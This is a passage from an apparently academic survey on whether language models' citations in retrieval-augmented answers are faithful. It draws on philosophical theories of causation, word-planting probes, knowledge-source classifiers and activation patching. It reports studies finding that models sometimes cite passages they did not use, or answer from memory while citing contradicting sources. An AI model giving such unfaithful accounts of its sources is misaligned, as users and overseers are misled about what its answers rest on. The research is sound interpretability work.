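Halpern and Pearl's definition blocks this step. It also lets us set recall to 0, but only if the model still answers "Berlin" when we return any variable on the document's route to its actual value. In the standby case, reading was actually 0. With both recall and reading at 0, the model no longer answers "Berlin", so we can't set recall to 0 and the document isn't a cause. They note that without this requirement, Billy's throw would count as a cause of the broken bottle. Fenton-Glynn (2016), in *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern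 and Pearl Definition*, likewise says that their definition handles some counterexamples to Woodward's.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified the definition by letting us freeze other variables only at their actual values. When the model both reads and recalls the answer, we therefore can't freeze recall off while we test the document. Removing the document alone never changes the answer, but removing the document and the memory together does, so each is part of a cause. In the standby case, reading is actually at 0, so we can freeze it there, and removing the memory then removes the answer. The memory is therefore a cause by itself, and the document isn't part of one.

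| Test | Is the document a cause when both are at work? | Is it a cause when it is on standby? |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | No |
| McCain | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern and Pearl | Yes | No |
| Halpern | Part of a cause | No |

These definitions are still disputed. In *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, Dyrkolbotn (2017) argues that the two main theories of this type violate a principle that follows from the ordinary meanings of "preemption" and "overdetermination".

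McCain also requires that a reason be a direct cause, and whether a cause is direct again depends on which variables are listed. If the list includes reading, the document is not a direct cause in either situation, but if reading is left off, the document meets all three of McCain's conditions in both. Flowerree's *Infection and Directness in the Interventionist Account of the Basing Relation* raises the same problem for people. If we hold fixed that something seems true to a person, and that she is disposed to believe what seems true to her, changing her evidence no longer changes her belief. On McCain's definition, her evidence would then never be a direct cause of her belief.

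A possible repair is to treat the reading state, rather than the document, as the reason. This is closer to McCain's own theory, in which reasons are mostly mental states. When the model both reads and recalls the answer, the reading state directly affects the answer, passes his test for an actual cause, and would be enough to produce the answer without recall. When the document is only a backup for recall, there is no such state for the answer to be based on. The repair works only if we can find the reading state inside the model and check that the model used it, because a model could extract "Berlin" from the document and still answer from memory.

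A finer description of the outcome may help too. Halpern considers a forest fire that lightning or a dropped match could have started alone, but that may burn more intensely with both. If we add variables for the fire's intensity, each becomes a cause in its own right. Similarly, the Berlin document raises the probability of the answer only from 98% to 99%, but this roughly doubles the odds, from 49 to 99. The document therefore caused some of the model's confidence, even if the model would have given the same answer without it. Reading the document might have contributed, or the word "Germany" in it might just have strengthened recall. To check, we could substitute a document that discusses Germany without mentioning its capital and see whether the odds still double.

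### Whether an overdetermined answer rests on the passage

Suppose we established that reading and recall both contributed to the model's answer. McCain discusses a similar case, in which Sally has good reasons for a belief and also badly wants it to be true, and either would be enough to make her believe it. On a simple counterfactual theory, her reasons aren't a cause, because she would have held the belief without them. On McCain's theory, her belief is based on her reasons, because they help cause it and would be enough without the wish. He adds that questionable influences probably affect a large share of anyone's beliefs. If their presence were enough to stop a belief from being based on reasons, few people would hold a belief for good reasons.

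The strongest argument for this view is that the alternative would leave some outcomes without a cause. Halpern and Pearl describe two arsonists who each drop a match in a dry forest, where either match would burn it down. If the presence of a second match meant that the first didn't count as a cause, and vice versa, neither arsonist would have caused the fire. Similarly, a pharmacist who remembers a dose and also reads it off the label has relied on the label. If prior knowledge ruled that out, a model could lose the ability to cite a source faithfully just by learning more.

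Someone who calls the Berlin citation post-rationalized can reply that a citation should show readers what the answer depends on. The model would have answered "Berlin" without the document, and could then have found the citation by matching the word. Because the model's prior knowledge and the document both supported that answer, it doesn't show whether the model will follow the document if it later changes, as the hospital's guideline did. The reader learns only that the source agreed with the model, which she could have found out by comparing the two texts.

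Memory might also affect how the model reads, in which case the two routes aren't separate. Flowerree describes an employer who correctly judges from an applicant's file that it is poor, but who would have judged it differently if the applicant's name had suggested that he was white. The evidence supports and causes the employer's belief, but bias affects how he interprets that evidence. Flowerree thinks wishful thinking often distorts people's assessment of evidence in this way. Similarly, a model that remembers "Berlin" might read a vague sentence as naming Berlin. McCain's third condition excludes a model that couldn't have read the sentence correctly without its memory, but not one that reads this document competently and would also find "Berlin" in documents that don't say so.

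McCain seems right about what produced the answer. If reading the document helped produce it, the model didn't come up with "Berlin" first and then look for a source, so "post-rationalized" is the wrong word. His critics are right that such a citation is a poor guide to what the model will do when the document changes. But both sides are arguing about a case in which we know that reading contributed, and a low removal score doesn't establish that. If the document played no part and was only available as a backup, the citation is not faithful on either view, although Swain's theory would still count the document as a basis.

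### Facts the model could not have learned

Researchers can rule out the model's memory as a source by using invented facts, or events from after its training. Only the passage can then supply the answer, apart from a lucky guess, so deleting it gives a clear result, as it did with the memo about room 14. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, use this principle to build a data set called AttriWiki. After extensive tests of what the model knows, its paired examples force the model to answer either from the context or from memory. They object that many earlier studies made the two sources conflict and inferred from the answer which one the model had used, which confuses where a model gets its information with how it resolves a conflict.

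Establishing that a fact is unfamiliar to the model takes some care. Brink and colleagues mention two common checks, using recent data and asking the model. But recent events can be predictable. For example, a company that has held its annual meeting in Omaha for decades will probably hold the next one there too. Asking the model can miss knowledge that is too weak to produce an answer unaided, as in the Kevlar case.

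Success on unfamiliar facts shows that a model can take an answer from a passage and does so when it has no alternative, but it doesn't show that the model does the same with familiar facts. Zhang and Li's biology agents followed reversed evidence much less often when they could see the gene names, so a test that only used hidden names would have greatly overestimated how often they follow the data.

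Training a classifier on cases with a single source doesn't solve this problem. We know the correct label for those cases because we made the other source unavailable. When a model has both sources, as it does for Berlin, we have no known label to check the classifier against.

Fine-tuning could connect the two kinds of test. We could invent a fact, check that the model follows a passage about it, and then train the model on the fact in stages, with more repetitions and more varied wording each time. At every stage, we would change the passage and see whether the answer changed to match. This would show how familiar a fact must be before the model stops following the passage. It would not show whether the model used the passage or its memory when the two agreed.

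## Planting words to see whether the citation moves

When a model's memory and a passage agree, the answer looks the same whichever one supplied it, but the citation might still be informative. Wallat and colleagues reasoned that if a citation reflects where an answer came from, adding an irrelevant document to the context should not change the citation as long as the answer stays the same. To test this, they copied a phrase from the model's answer into another document and ran the model again. If the model now cites that document, it seems to choose its citations by matching words.

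### Carl Weathers and the State of the Union

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the 2024 paper, used Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer trained to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The 1,444 questions came from NaturalQuestions, a collection of real users' questions with answers in Wikipedia. For each question, the model received five passages of about 100 tokens each. It typically attached its citations to phrases of about four tokens, not to whole sentences.

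In one example, the question was who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*. The model answered "Carl Weathers" and cited documents 1 and 2. The researchers then appended "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and added this passage to the context as document 5. On the second run, the model gave the same name and cited documents 1, 2 and 5.

They planted phrases in three kinds of document: those from unrelated questions, those the model had listed as relevant but never cited, and those it had cited for a different statement. The last two kinds were already in the context. A rerun counted only if the original statement reappeared in the new answer, because otherwise there was no citation to compare.

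| Document that received the phrase | All reruns | Reruns with the same statement | Model cited the document for it | Share of reruns with the same statement | Share of all reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
| Relevant but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for another statement | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

### What the 57 percent counts

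The paper's abstract reports that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness, but its conclusion more carefully applies the figure to insertions. The figure doesn't measure how many of the citations Command R+ normally gives are unfaithful. Similarly, a company that sends its staff a fake phishing email can count how many people click the link, but that doesn't show how many of the links they clicked last month were malicious. The model's original citations of documents 1 and 2 may both have been faithful, and it kept them when it added document 5. Command R+ cites three documents per statement on average, so it can easily add one without dropping any.

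Only the random documents strictly test the condition that Wallat and colleagues set out, because only they add irrelevant material to the context. The higher rates come from altering existing documents, which were often related to the question. A passage about the *Rocky* films that ends with "Carl Weathers" is fairly close to a statement that he was in them. This may explain much of the gap between 12 and 57 percent.

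The researchers checked whether the planted documents had started to support the answers. When the model had cited a planted document, they reran it with only that document in the context. The model repeated its original statement in 14 to 21 percent of cases, compared with 30 to 43 percent when they supplied documents it had originally cited. They concluded that most of the planted documents don't contain the claim.

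These figures also give some reason to doubt that the 57 percent shows memory supplied most of the answers. A model that was mostly recalling its answers should have repeated them with almost any document in front of it, but it usually failed to repeat the statement. This isn't strong evidence that the answers came from the passages, since a model trained to answer from documents may decline or change its wording when its only document is useless.

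### A control without planted words

The model might have cited some planted passages even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the probe with a control for this. They used a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and told it to answer only from five numbered passages, to end every sentence with exactly one citation, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages didn't contain the answer. From each sentence, they took the four consecutive words with the most characters and appended them to another passage. They then found the sentence in the new answer most similar to the original and checked its citation.

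Khan and Bhuyan asked the model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It named Heath Ledger and cited passage 1, from an article about him. Passage 4 summarized the plot of a Batman television episode and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. When they appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to passage 4, the model gave the same answer but cited passage 4, although passage 1 was still in the context.

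To find how many such citations the planted words caused, they compare two rates:

attributable rate = share citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

For a passage that was in the context but uncited, the control rate is zero, and we can work this out without running anything. Removing the four planted words restores the original context. Because the model always chose the most probable next token, it would give the original answer again, which didn't cite the passage. Khan and Bhuyan checked 10,720 records and found six exceptions, all from answers that repeated a sentence.

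When the words are planted in a passage that the model had already cited for a different sentence, the control rate depends on which citations we count. If a citation anywhere in the answer counts, the control rate is 100 percent, because the researchers picked passages the model already cited. On NaturalQuestions, 58 of 69 answers, or 84 percent, cited the passage after planting. Planting therefore lowered the rate by 16 points, so the 84 percent doesn't show that post-rationalization is common. If only the citation on the matching sentence counts, the control rate is close to zero and planting raises it by 11 to 20 points, depending on the data set. Wallat and colleagues counted citations for the particular statement, so the 100 percent control doesn't undermine their figure of 55 percent.

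A test that plants words in a passage from an unrelated question needs a control run, because nobody can deduce how often a model would cite that passage without the planted words. In the control run, the unrelated passage was cited 17 times in 7,625 records, or 0.2 percent.

| Data set | Citations that moved to an uncited passage | Attributable rate | 95% confidence interval | Attributable rate for a random passage |
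|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalQuestions | 52 of 371 | 14.0% | 10.4–17.8% | 10.8% |
| QAMPARI | 29 of 319 | 9.1% | 6.2–12.0% | 4.4% |
| HAGRID | 64 of 433 | 14.8% | 11.8–18.2% | 7.6% |
| RAGTruth | 25 of 864 | 2.9% | 1.8–3.9% | 2.1% |

The first three data sets draw on Wikipedia. RAGTruth uses other web pages and produces longer answers, and Khan and Bhuyan can't tell which difference explains its lower rate. They summarize the Wikipedia results as about one unfaithful citation in seven, though the rate for QAMPARI is closer to one in eleven. This summary has the same problem as the 57 percent figure, because it describes citations that moved when someone planted words, not citations in ordinary use.

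On NaturalQuestions, the two studies found similar results for random passages (12 and 10.8 percent) but very different results for passages that were in the context but uncited (57 and 14 percent). The citation format probably accounts for some of this difference, because Qwen had to drop its original citation to cite the planted passage, while Command R+ could cite both. But that should have affected the results for random passages too. The difference probably also arose because Command R+ had itself picked out its uncited documents as relevant, whereas Qwen's could be any that the search returned.

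### Search agents trained on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then used the probe to test whether a model that learns to answer correctly also learns to cite faithfully. Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are agents that learned through reinforcement learning to search, read and answer. During training, a program rewarded each agent when its final answer matched a reference answer. R-Search also received rewards for steps in its search. None of these rewards depended on which passage the agent cited. All three agents started as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so we can compare each one with that model.

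| | NaturalQuestions | QAMPARI | HAGRID | RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's attributable rate | 14.0% | 9.1% | 14.8% | 2.9% |
| Search-R1, difference in points | −1.2 | +4.3 | −0.9 | +1.3 |
| ReSearch, difference in points | +0.1 | −1.6 | −1.2 | +0.8 |
| R-Search, difference in points | +0.7 | +3.1 | +3.8 | +3.0 |

Only one of the twelve differences is statistically significant, and it is for the worse. R-Search's citations on RAGTruth moved 3.0 points more often than the base model's (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8 points; p = 0.002 after correcting for testing three agents). The effect was smaller and no longer significant when the researchers planted words in random passages, or when they counted citations anywhere in the answer.

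The samples were large enough to give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 7 percentage points. A drop of that size would halve the rate on NaturalQuestions and was impossible on RAGTruth, where the base rate was only 2.9 percent. The experiment therefore makes a very large improvement unlikely, but it could have missed a drop from 14 to 11 percent due to training.

The test may also not suit these agents well, because they had learned to search over several turns and to write in their own format. Khan and Bhuyan turned off the agents' searching and gave every model the same five passages, so that differences in what the agents found would not affect the comparison. The agents might cite differently when they have chosen the documents themselves.

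The agents also declined to answer at different rates. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions and the base model to 37 percent, while R-Search declined least often on every data set. The comparison therefore covers somewhat different questions for each model. If R-Search attempted more questions whose passages offered only weak support, its citations might have moved more easily for that reason.

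Even a clear difference would not have isolated the effect of reinforcement learning, because the study had no model trained on the same data by another method. Khan and Bhuyan suggest changing the training reward to penalize citations that follow planted words.

### The answer and the marker

In the Heath Ledger example, the answer "Heath Ledger" and the "[4]" after the sentence can have different bases, and the probe tests only the basis for the citation marker. The marker moved to the television episode, so the copied words evidently influenced the choice of marker. The name could still have come from the article about Ledger, which was in the context both times.

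The model probably knew the answer, as Khan and Bhuyan say, but a model can know an answer and still take it from a passage. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested this for Qwen2.5-7B by changing a number, usually a year, in every retrieved passage and asking the question again. In 220 cases, the model could produce the original number without any passages, but it gave the new number in 191 of them.

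A wrong citation doesn't show that the answer lacked a good source, either. Wiley was wrong about how he knew the bird was a roadrunner, but his belief still had a good basis.

The order in which a model writes its answer and citations also can't show whether the answer came from the cited documents. According to Cohere's *Model Card for C4AI Command R+*, the model by default first lists the relevant documents and those it will cite, then writes a full answer without citations, and finally writes the answer again with the citations inserted. It adds the citations last whether or not the answer came from the documents. Similarly, a historian who drafts a chapter from her notes and adds the footnotes a week later may attach the wrong footnote to a sentence that did come from her notes.

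An older experiment also suggests that something can change a model's citation markers while barely affecting its answers. Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, labeled each passage as written by a human or by a language model, then swapped the labels. Each question had exactly one relevant passage among those retrieved. In one comparison, a human had written the relevant passage and a language model had written the others. With the correct labels, 53.4 percent of the passages that the model Mistral cited were relevant, but with the labels swapped only 44.0 percent were. The share of correct answers barely changed, from 77.4 to 77.2 percent.

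The authorship labels affected the citation markers without making the answers noticeably better or worse on average, because who wrote a passage has nothing to do with whether it contains the answer. Individual answers could still have improved or worsened, or come from a different source while staying correct. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) report similar evidence from inside a model. They infer that one Llama model decides whether to cite largely by matching names, in a process that may run in parallel with answering.

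A citation that stays the same doesn't show that the answer came from the passage either. Suppose a model answers from memory that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then checks which document says so and cites that one. Planting "Berlin" in a document about something else would not change the citation, so the model would pass the probe every time even though all its citations were post-rationalized.

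### Whether the model was just following instructions

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that when the model cites the passage with the planted words, it may be following instructions rather than citing unfaithfully. They had told it to answer from the passages and to cite one for each sentence, and after planting, the passage does contain the words of the answer. They haven't checked the flagged cases by hand to see how often this explanation fits.

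The obedience explanation partly fits the paper's own example. The episode's title is "Christmas with the Joker", and passage 4 mentions the Joker just before it breaks off with "Heath Ledger plays the", so a reader could easily complete the sentence with "Joker". But passage 4 doesn't mention *The Dark Knight*, and the article about Ledger in passage 1 answers the question properly. Obedience may therefore explain why the model found passage 4 acceptable, but not why it preferred passage 4 to passage 1.

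We could test the two readings by planting whole sentences. "Heath Ledger plays the piano in an old photograph" contains the same four words but doesn't mention the Joker. "The villain in Nolan's 2008 Batman film was the Australian actor Ledger" supports the answer with mostly different words. The model should tend to cite the piano sentence if it matches words, but not if it looks for support. In the latter case, it might cite the sentence about Nolan's film, which would be a correct citation.

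Planting words might also change the source of the answer, not only the citation. If the model reads "Carl Weathers" at the end of the Nixon passage and is influenced by it, the new citation reflects a real influence. Wallat and colleagues note that their test assumes this doesn't happen, and that checking the assumption would require looking at the model's internal states.

### Testing both in one run

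To separate the source of an answer from the source of its citation, we need to change one thing that shows up in the answer and another that can attract the citation. Abbas and colleagues do the first by changing a number in the passages. They treat an answer as coming from the context if it gives the new number and from memory if it gives the old one. When they changed the Seljuk Empire's start date to 1866, Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of the altered passages.

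Across six models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2 to 15.7 percent of the classifiable answers came from memory. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 percent of the answers from memory included a citation, about the same share as for answers from the passages. Those citations were incorrect as well as unfaithful, because the edit had removed the old number from every passage.

Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not the titles, so a passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" still showed the original year. Correcting this lowered the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7 to 8.2 percent. The rate also depended on how far they moved the dates, with 4.6 percent for changes of two to five years and 16.3 percent for changes of more than a century, presumably because the model rejected implausible dates. Small changes are therefore better for finding out where an answer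 came from.

A combined test, which neither study ran, could use a question whose answer is a date given in only one passage. We would change 1037 to 1041 in that passage and append "the Seljuk Empire began in" to another passage, about Seljuk carpets. The planted words could lead the model to cite the carpet passage, but they contain no date, so they can't be the source of the date in its answer.

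| Year in the answer | Passage cited | Likely source of the answer | What the marker tells us |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1041 | The dated passage | The dated passage | The marker matches the source |
| 1041 | The carpet passage | The dated passage | The copied words attracted the marker |
| 1037 | The dated passage | Memory | The model cited a passage that contradicts its answer |
| 1037 | The carpet passage | Memory | The copied words may have attracted the marker |

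We would also need runs with only the changed date and runs with only the planted words, to check that neither change affects the other's result. Planting a phrase of the same length that is unrelated to the answer would show whether the marker moves towards any added text. We should vary the position of the words too, because Khan and Bhuyan always put them at the end of the passage, where they may stand out.

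The second row of the table is the most interesting because it covers cases where the model read the answer in one passage and cited another. Existing figures suggest that this happens. On questions about Wikipedia, planted words moved 9 to 15 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's citations, but Abbas and colleagues traced only 4.6 to 8.2 percent of its answers to memory when they changed dates by small or moderate amounts. If both rates held for the same questions, some of the moved citations would belong to answers the model had read in a passage. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different questions and prompts.

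The design works best for questions with a numerical answer. Some models will detect the edit. In about a quarter of its records, Qwen2.5-14B gave the new number but added the original one and a warning that the source looked wrong. This happened in 8 percent of records when the edit changed the number by only a few years.

Like other tests that rewrite a passage, this one can't show whether the original answer came from the passage or the model's memory when both gave 1037.

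## Reading and editing the model's internal states

Planting words in a document can change where a model gets its answer or which document it cites, and the finished text doesn't show which of these happened. Someone with the model's weights can also look at its internal states while it writes. The simplest methods only read these states, while others change them to see how the output is affected.

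### Attention weights

Attention is the natural place to start, because anything a passage contributes to an answer has to pass through attention heads. At each position, a head gives a score eᵢ to every position i up to the current one and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

weight on position i = exp(eᵢ) ÷ (exp(e₁) + exp(e₂) + …)

The head then brings information from those positions to the current one in proportion to the weights. If a head puts most of its weight on the word "Berlin" in the first document when the model is about to write "Berlin", this suggests but does not prove that the model copied the word from there.

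Researchers argued for several years about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jain and Wallace found in 2019 that attention weights often didn't correlate with gradient-based measures of importance, and that a completely different set of weights often gave the same prediction. Serrano and Smith changed the weights and found that they often failed to identify what mattered most to the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation, and that substitute weights did badly on one of their tests. Most of these experiments used small text classifiers with a single attention mechanism. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that the debate did not settle whether attention can explain a prediction.

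A language model has hundreds of attention heads that do different jobs. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) gave a model a report of a football game and asked for the length of Neil Rackers' shortest field goal. The model answered and added that he had made three, from 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head attended to those three distances in the report, while two others attended to unrelated words. Averaging over all the heads mixes the useful ones with the rest, which may be why average attention worked for one model and failed for another in the ContextCite tests.

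AT2 gives each attention head its own coefficient and scores a passage by the weighted sum of the attention it receives. The coefficients are fitted to predict how the response's probability changes when random parts of the context are deleted, using 32 random deletions for each of 2,000 examples. Scoring a new response then takes less than half as long as running the model once. The scores are about as good as those from a method that makes many deletions for every response.

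"Good" here means good at predicting the effects of deletions. In the Berlin case, heads that usually copy from the context might attend to the first document, so AT2 would give it a high score even though deleting it changes almost nothing. That score might be right, but a deletion test would count it as an error.

### Gradients and MIRAGE

A gradient measures how quickly the output would change if we slightly changed a number inside the model. One backward pass, which calculates from the output back to the input, gives the gradient for every word at once. A common score for a word is the size of the gradient with respect to its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word when it enters the model.

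Gradients measure the effect of very small changes, so they can miss large influences. As a token's logit rises, its probability p rises at a rate of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when p is 0.99. A passage with the same effect on the logit therefore gets a gradient score about 25 times lower when the answer's probability is 0.99 than when it is 0.5.

Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, combine gradients with a deletion. Their method, MIRAGE, turns a finished answer into a set of citations:

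1. For each token of the answer, compute the model's next-token probabilities with the retrieved documents (P) and without them (Q). Measure the shift by the KL divergence, which is the sum of P(w) × log(P(w) ÷ Q(w)) over all tokens w.
2. Keep the tokens with a large shift, for instance those more than one standard deviation above the answer's average.
3. For each token kept, find the token that the model would have chosen without the documents after the same opening words. Take the gradient of the difference between the two tokens' probabilities with respect to each word in the documents.
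4. Cite the documents that contain the highest-scoring words, such as the top 5 percent.

We can apply the first step to two earlier examples, treating all other tokens as a single alternative. The memo that raised the probability of "room 14" from 0.05 to 0.95 produces a shift of 2.65. The document that raised "Berlin" from 0.98 to 0.99 produces a shift of 0.003, so MIRAGE would probably discard "Berlin" at the second step. Even if it kept the word, the model's choice without the documents would also be "Berlin", so the gradient of the difference would be zero. MIRAGE looks inside the model only when deleting the documents shows that a token depends on them, so it can't help when the model would have given the same answer without them.

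Qi and colleagues tested MIRAGE on 1,144 short answers in five languages. It matched human judgments 83 percent of the time, or 87 percent after they tuned its threshold on 142 examples. An entailment model, which predicts whether one text follows from another, matched them 68 percent of the time in the original languages and 84 percent after machine translation into English. They had no human labels for longer answers, so they used the entailment model to score the citations. By this measure, MIRAGE's citations for one model had an F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the citations the model wrote itself. For a second model, the scores were 27.6 and 26.0.

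The annotators and the entailment model both judged whether a document supported the answer, so these comparisons measure citation correctness, and a perfectly faithful method's citations would sometimes differ from their judgments. Qi and colleagues say their figures measure plausibility. They base their case for faithfulness on MIRAGE's use of internal computations and on a few examples.

In one example, a model wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document said that the code stops the siren after a false alarm. The model cited this document and the entailment model marked the citation as correct, but MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE, because the document doesn't say that the code prevents alarms. But if the model got the idea of the keypad from that document and misstated what the code does, a method that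 traces influence should have found the document.

### Probes for the source of an answer

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's internal state as input. The simplest kind multiplies each number in the state by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Researchers have trained probes to predict whether an answer came from the context or from memory. Tighidet, Mei and colleagues, in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, used prompts that contradicted what the model knew. Brink and colleagues built their data set AttriWiki to avoid such conflicts, as described earlier, and report their probes' results in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*.

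To make the labels, they took names from Wikipedia passages and used three prompts to test whether the model could produce each name without its passage. If any prompt succeeded, they deleted every mention of the name from the passage and had the model complete a sentence that required it, so the name had to come from memory. If all three failed, they left the name in the passage and removed a different one, so that a missing name would not reveal the label.

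They trained probes on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. A linear probe that combined the layers at the first generated token reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.92, averaged over the two classes. A small neural network that read the state at the last token of the name reached 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.65 to 0.68, so the wording revealed some of the labels but not most of them. On the benchmark from Tighidet and colleagues, the new linear probe scored 0.77 to 0.81 and the older one 0.64 to 0.76.

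The linear probe also labeled at least 92 percent of answers correctly on two other sets of questions. In one set, every question came with a passage that the model needed to answer it. In the other, no question had a passage. A probe that only detected whether a passage was present would have done just as well, so Brink and colleagues paired questions that the model could answer from memory with random passages. The probe still labeled 92 percent of those answers as coming from memory.

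The researchers then tested the probes on unrelated passages that happened to contain the answer word for word. The linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and the neural network's to 0.54, close to chance. The neural network had apparently learned to look for repeated names. The researchers assumed that the model hadn't copied the answer from these passages, but a model can copy a word from an unrelated passage, so some of the probes' "errors" may have been correct.

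For the Berlin problem, the most relevant test is the one in which the passage and the model's memory could both supply the answer.

| Examples | Is the answer in the passage? | Does the model know it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, from context | Yes | No | Context, by design |
| Training, from memory | No | Yes | Memory, by design |
| Both sources available | Yes | Yes | Context in 87.1% of cases, according to the probe |

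Brink and colleagues conclude that models overwhelmingly use the context when they have both sources, and that the probe doesn't just detect whether the model has stored the fact. The second conclusion follows from the result, but the first needs more support. In the training examples, the answer came from the context exactly when a relevant passage contained it, so a probe that had learned to detect such a passage would also label most of the last row as context, even if the model had recalled every answer.

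### Why a readable signal may not be a used one

Even if a probe identified the source of every answer correctly, the state it detects could be a by-product of the process that produced the answer. A model's internal states may differ after reading and after recall in ways that don't affect what it writes next.

In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared a model's internal states with and without a passage and trained a classifier to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data. Given one passage that was in the training data and one that wasn't, the classifier would rank them correctly 71 to 95 percent of the time, depending on the model. Measures based on the probability the model assigned to the text would do so 55 to 60 percent of the time. Yu and colleagues stress that their method doesn't establish whether an answer came from training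 or from the context, because a model that has seen a document in training may still read it in the context.

They also added random noise to blocks of layers, and in one model the classifier's score fell by 41 points. They call this causal evidence that the layers help to preserve the signal. But they measured the classifier's performance, not the model's text, so the experiment shows where the signal can be found but not whether the model's answers depend on it. Testing that would require changing the state and checking whether the answer changes.

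### Copying a state from one run into another

Activation patching does this by copying an internal state from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the one thing we want to trace.
2. Run the first prompt and save the model's internal states.
3. Run the second prompt, but overwrite one state, such as the output of one head at one position, with the saved copy. Let the rest of the run continue from there.
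4. Compare the output with the outputs of the two ordinary runs.
5. Repeat this for the other states of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what we trace. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" finds states that carry the landmark, while patching between the first prompt and its Italian translation finds states that carry the language.

For the tenant's question about notice, we could compare a passage that says 60 days with one that says 45. The first run is the "clean" run and the second the "corrupted" one. We measure each output by its logit difference, the logit of "60" minus the logit of "45", which is the logarithm of the odds between them. Suppose we get these results:

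| Run | Logit difference | Odds of "60" against "45" |
|---|---|---|
| Clean: the passage says 60 | 4 | 55 to 1 |
| Corrupted: the passage says 45 | −2 | 1 to 7 |
| Patched: the passage says 45, but one head's output comes from the clean run | 2.5 | 12 to 1 |

The normalized score is the share of the gap between the two ordinary runs that the patch closes:

score = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted) = (2.5 + 2) ÷ (4 + 2) = 0.75

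A score of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behavior. Here the passage contains the number 45, but one head's output makes the model answer "60". The question, the language and the name of the state are the same in both runs. Only the number differs, so the head's output carries much of the information about it.

A patch can also get a fairly high score by damaging the model. If it scrambled the model so badly that both numbers got the same logit, the logit difference would rise from −2 to 0, for a score of 0.33. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore advise checking the two logits separately. They prefer logit differences to probabilities because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

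Patching also needs two runs that behave differently. If we compare the Berlin document with a page about pruning roses, the model answers "Berlin" both times. The runs then differ by only about 0.7 logits, compared with 6 in the tenant's case, so small disturbances could produce large scores. Changing the capital in the document to Tokyo would widen the gap, but the document would then conflict with the model's memory instead of agreeing with it.

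### Sufficient states and necessary states

In the tenant example, we copied a clean state into the corrupted run. Researchers call this denoising, and it tests whether the state is sufficient to restore the behavior. We could also test whether the clean state is necessary to maintain the behavior by copying the corrupted state into the clean run, which is called noising.

The two tests can give different results. Suppose we copy the same head's output from the 45-day run into the 60-day run, and the logit difference falls only from 4 to 3.4. The head's output was enough to restore three quarters of the gap, but replacing it removes only a tenth. This could happen if a second head also reads the number from the passage. Heimersheim and Nanda explain the general pattern with two components, A and B, that feed into a third.

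| Patch | The output needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into the corrupted run | No effect | Restores the behavior |
| Corrupted A into the clean run | Breaks the behavior | No effect |

If a model needs two components to produce its answer, denoising them one at a time misses both, because restoring one leaves the other corrupted. If either component is enough, noising them one at a time misses both, just as deleting one of two duplicate memos leaves the answer unchanged. Noising can also miss an important head when backup components compensate for it. Neither test is reliable alone unless we already know how the components combine.

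Denoising also favors states near the end of the computation. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a made-up circuit in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising finds the head, the neuron and both words, but denoising finds only the neuron, because its clean state already contains the result of everything before it. In the same way, the final state of the residual stream is always sufficient for the next token. A sufficient state in a late layer may hold only the finished answer and no information about where it came from.

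This kind of sufficiency is weaker than the kind McCain requires. His third condition removes the other direct causes of a belief, while denoising leaves the rest of the corrupted run in place, including whatever the model recalls. A patched state that restores "60" may do so only in combination with stored knowledge of the tenancy rule.

### Estimating many patches at once

Exact patching takes one run for each state, which becomes expensive in a model with a thousand heads. Attribution patching estimates the effects from a gradient. If a patch would change a state from a to a + δ, and M is the output measure, such as the logit difference, then

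effect ≈ (gradient of M at a) · δ

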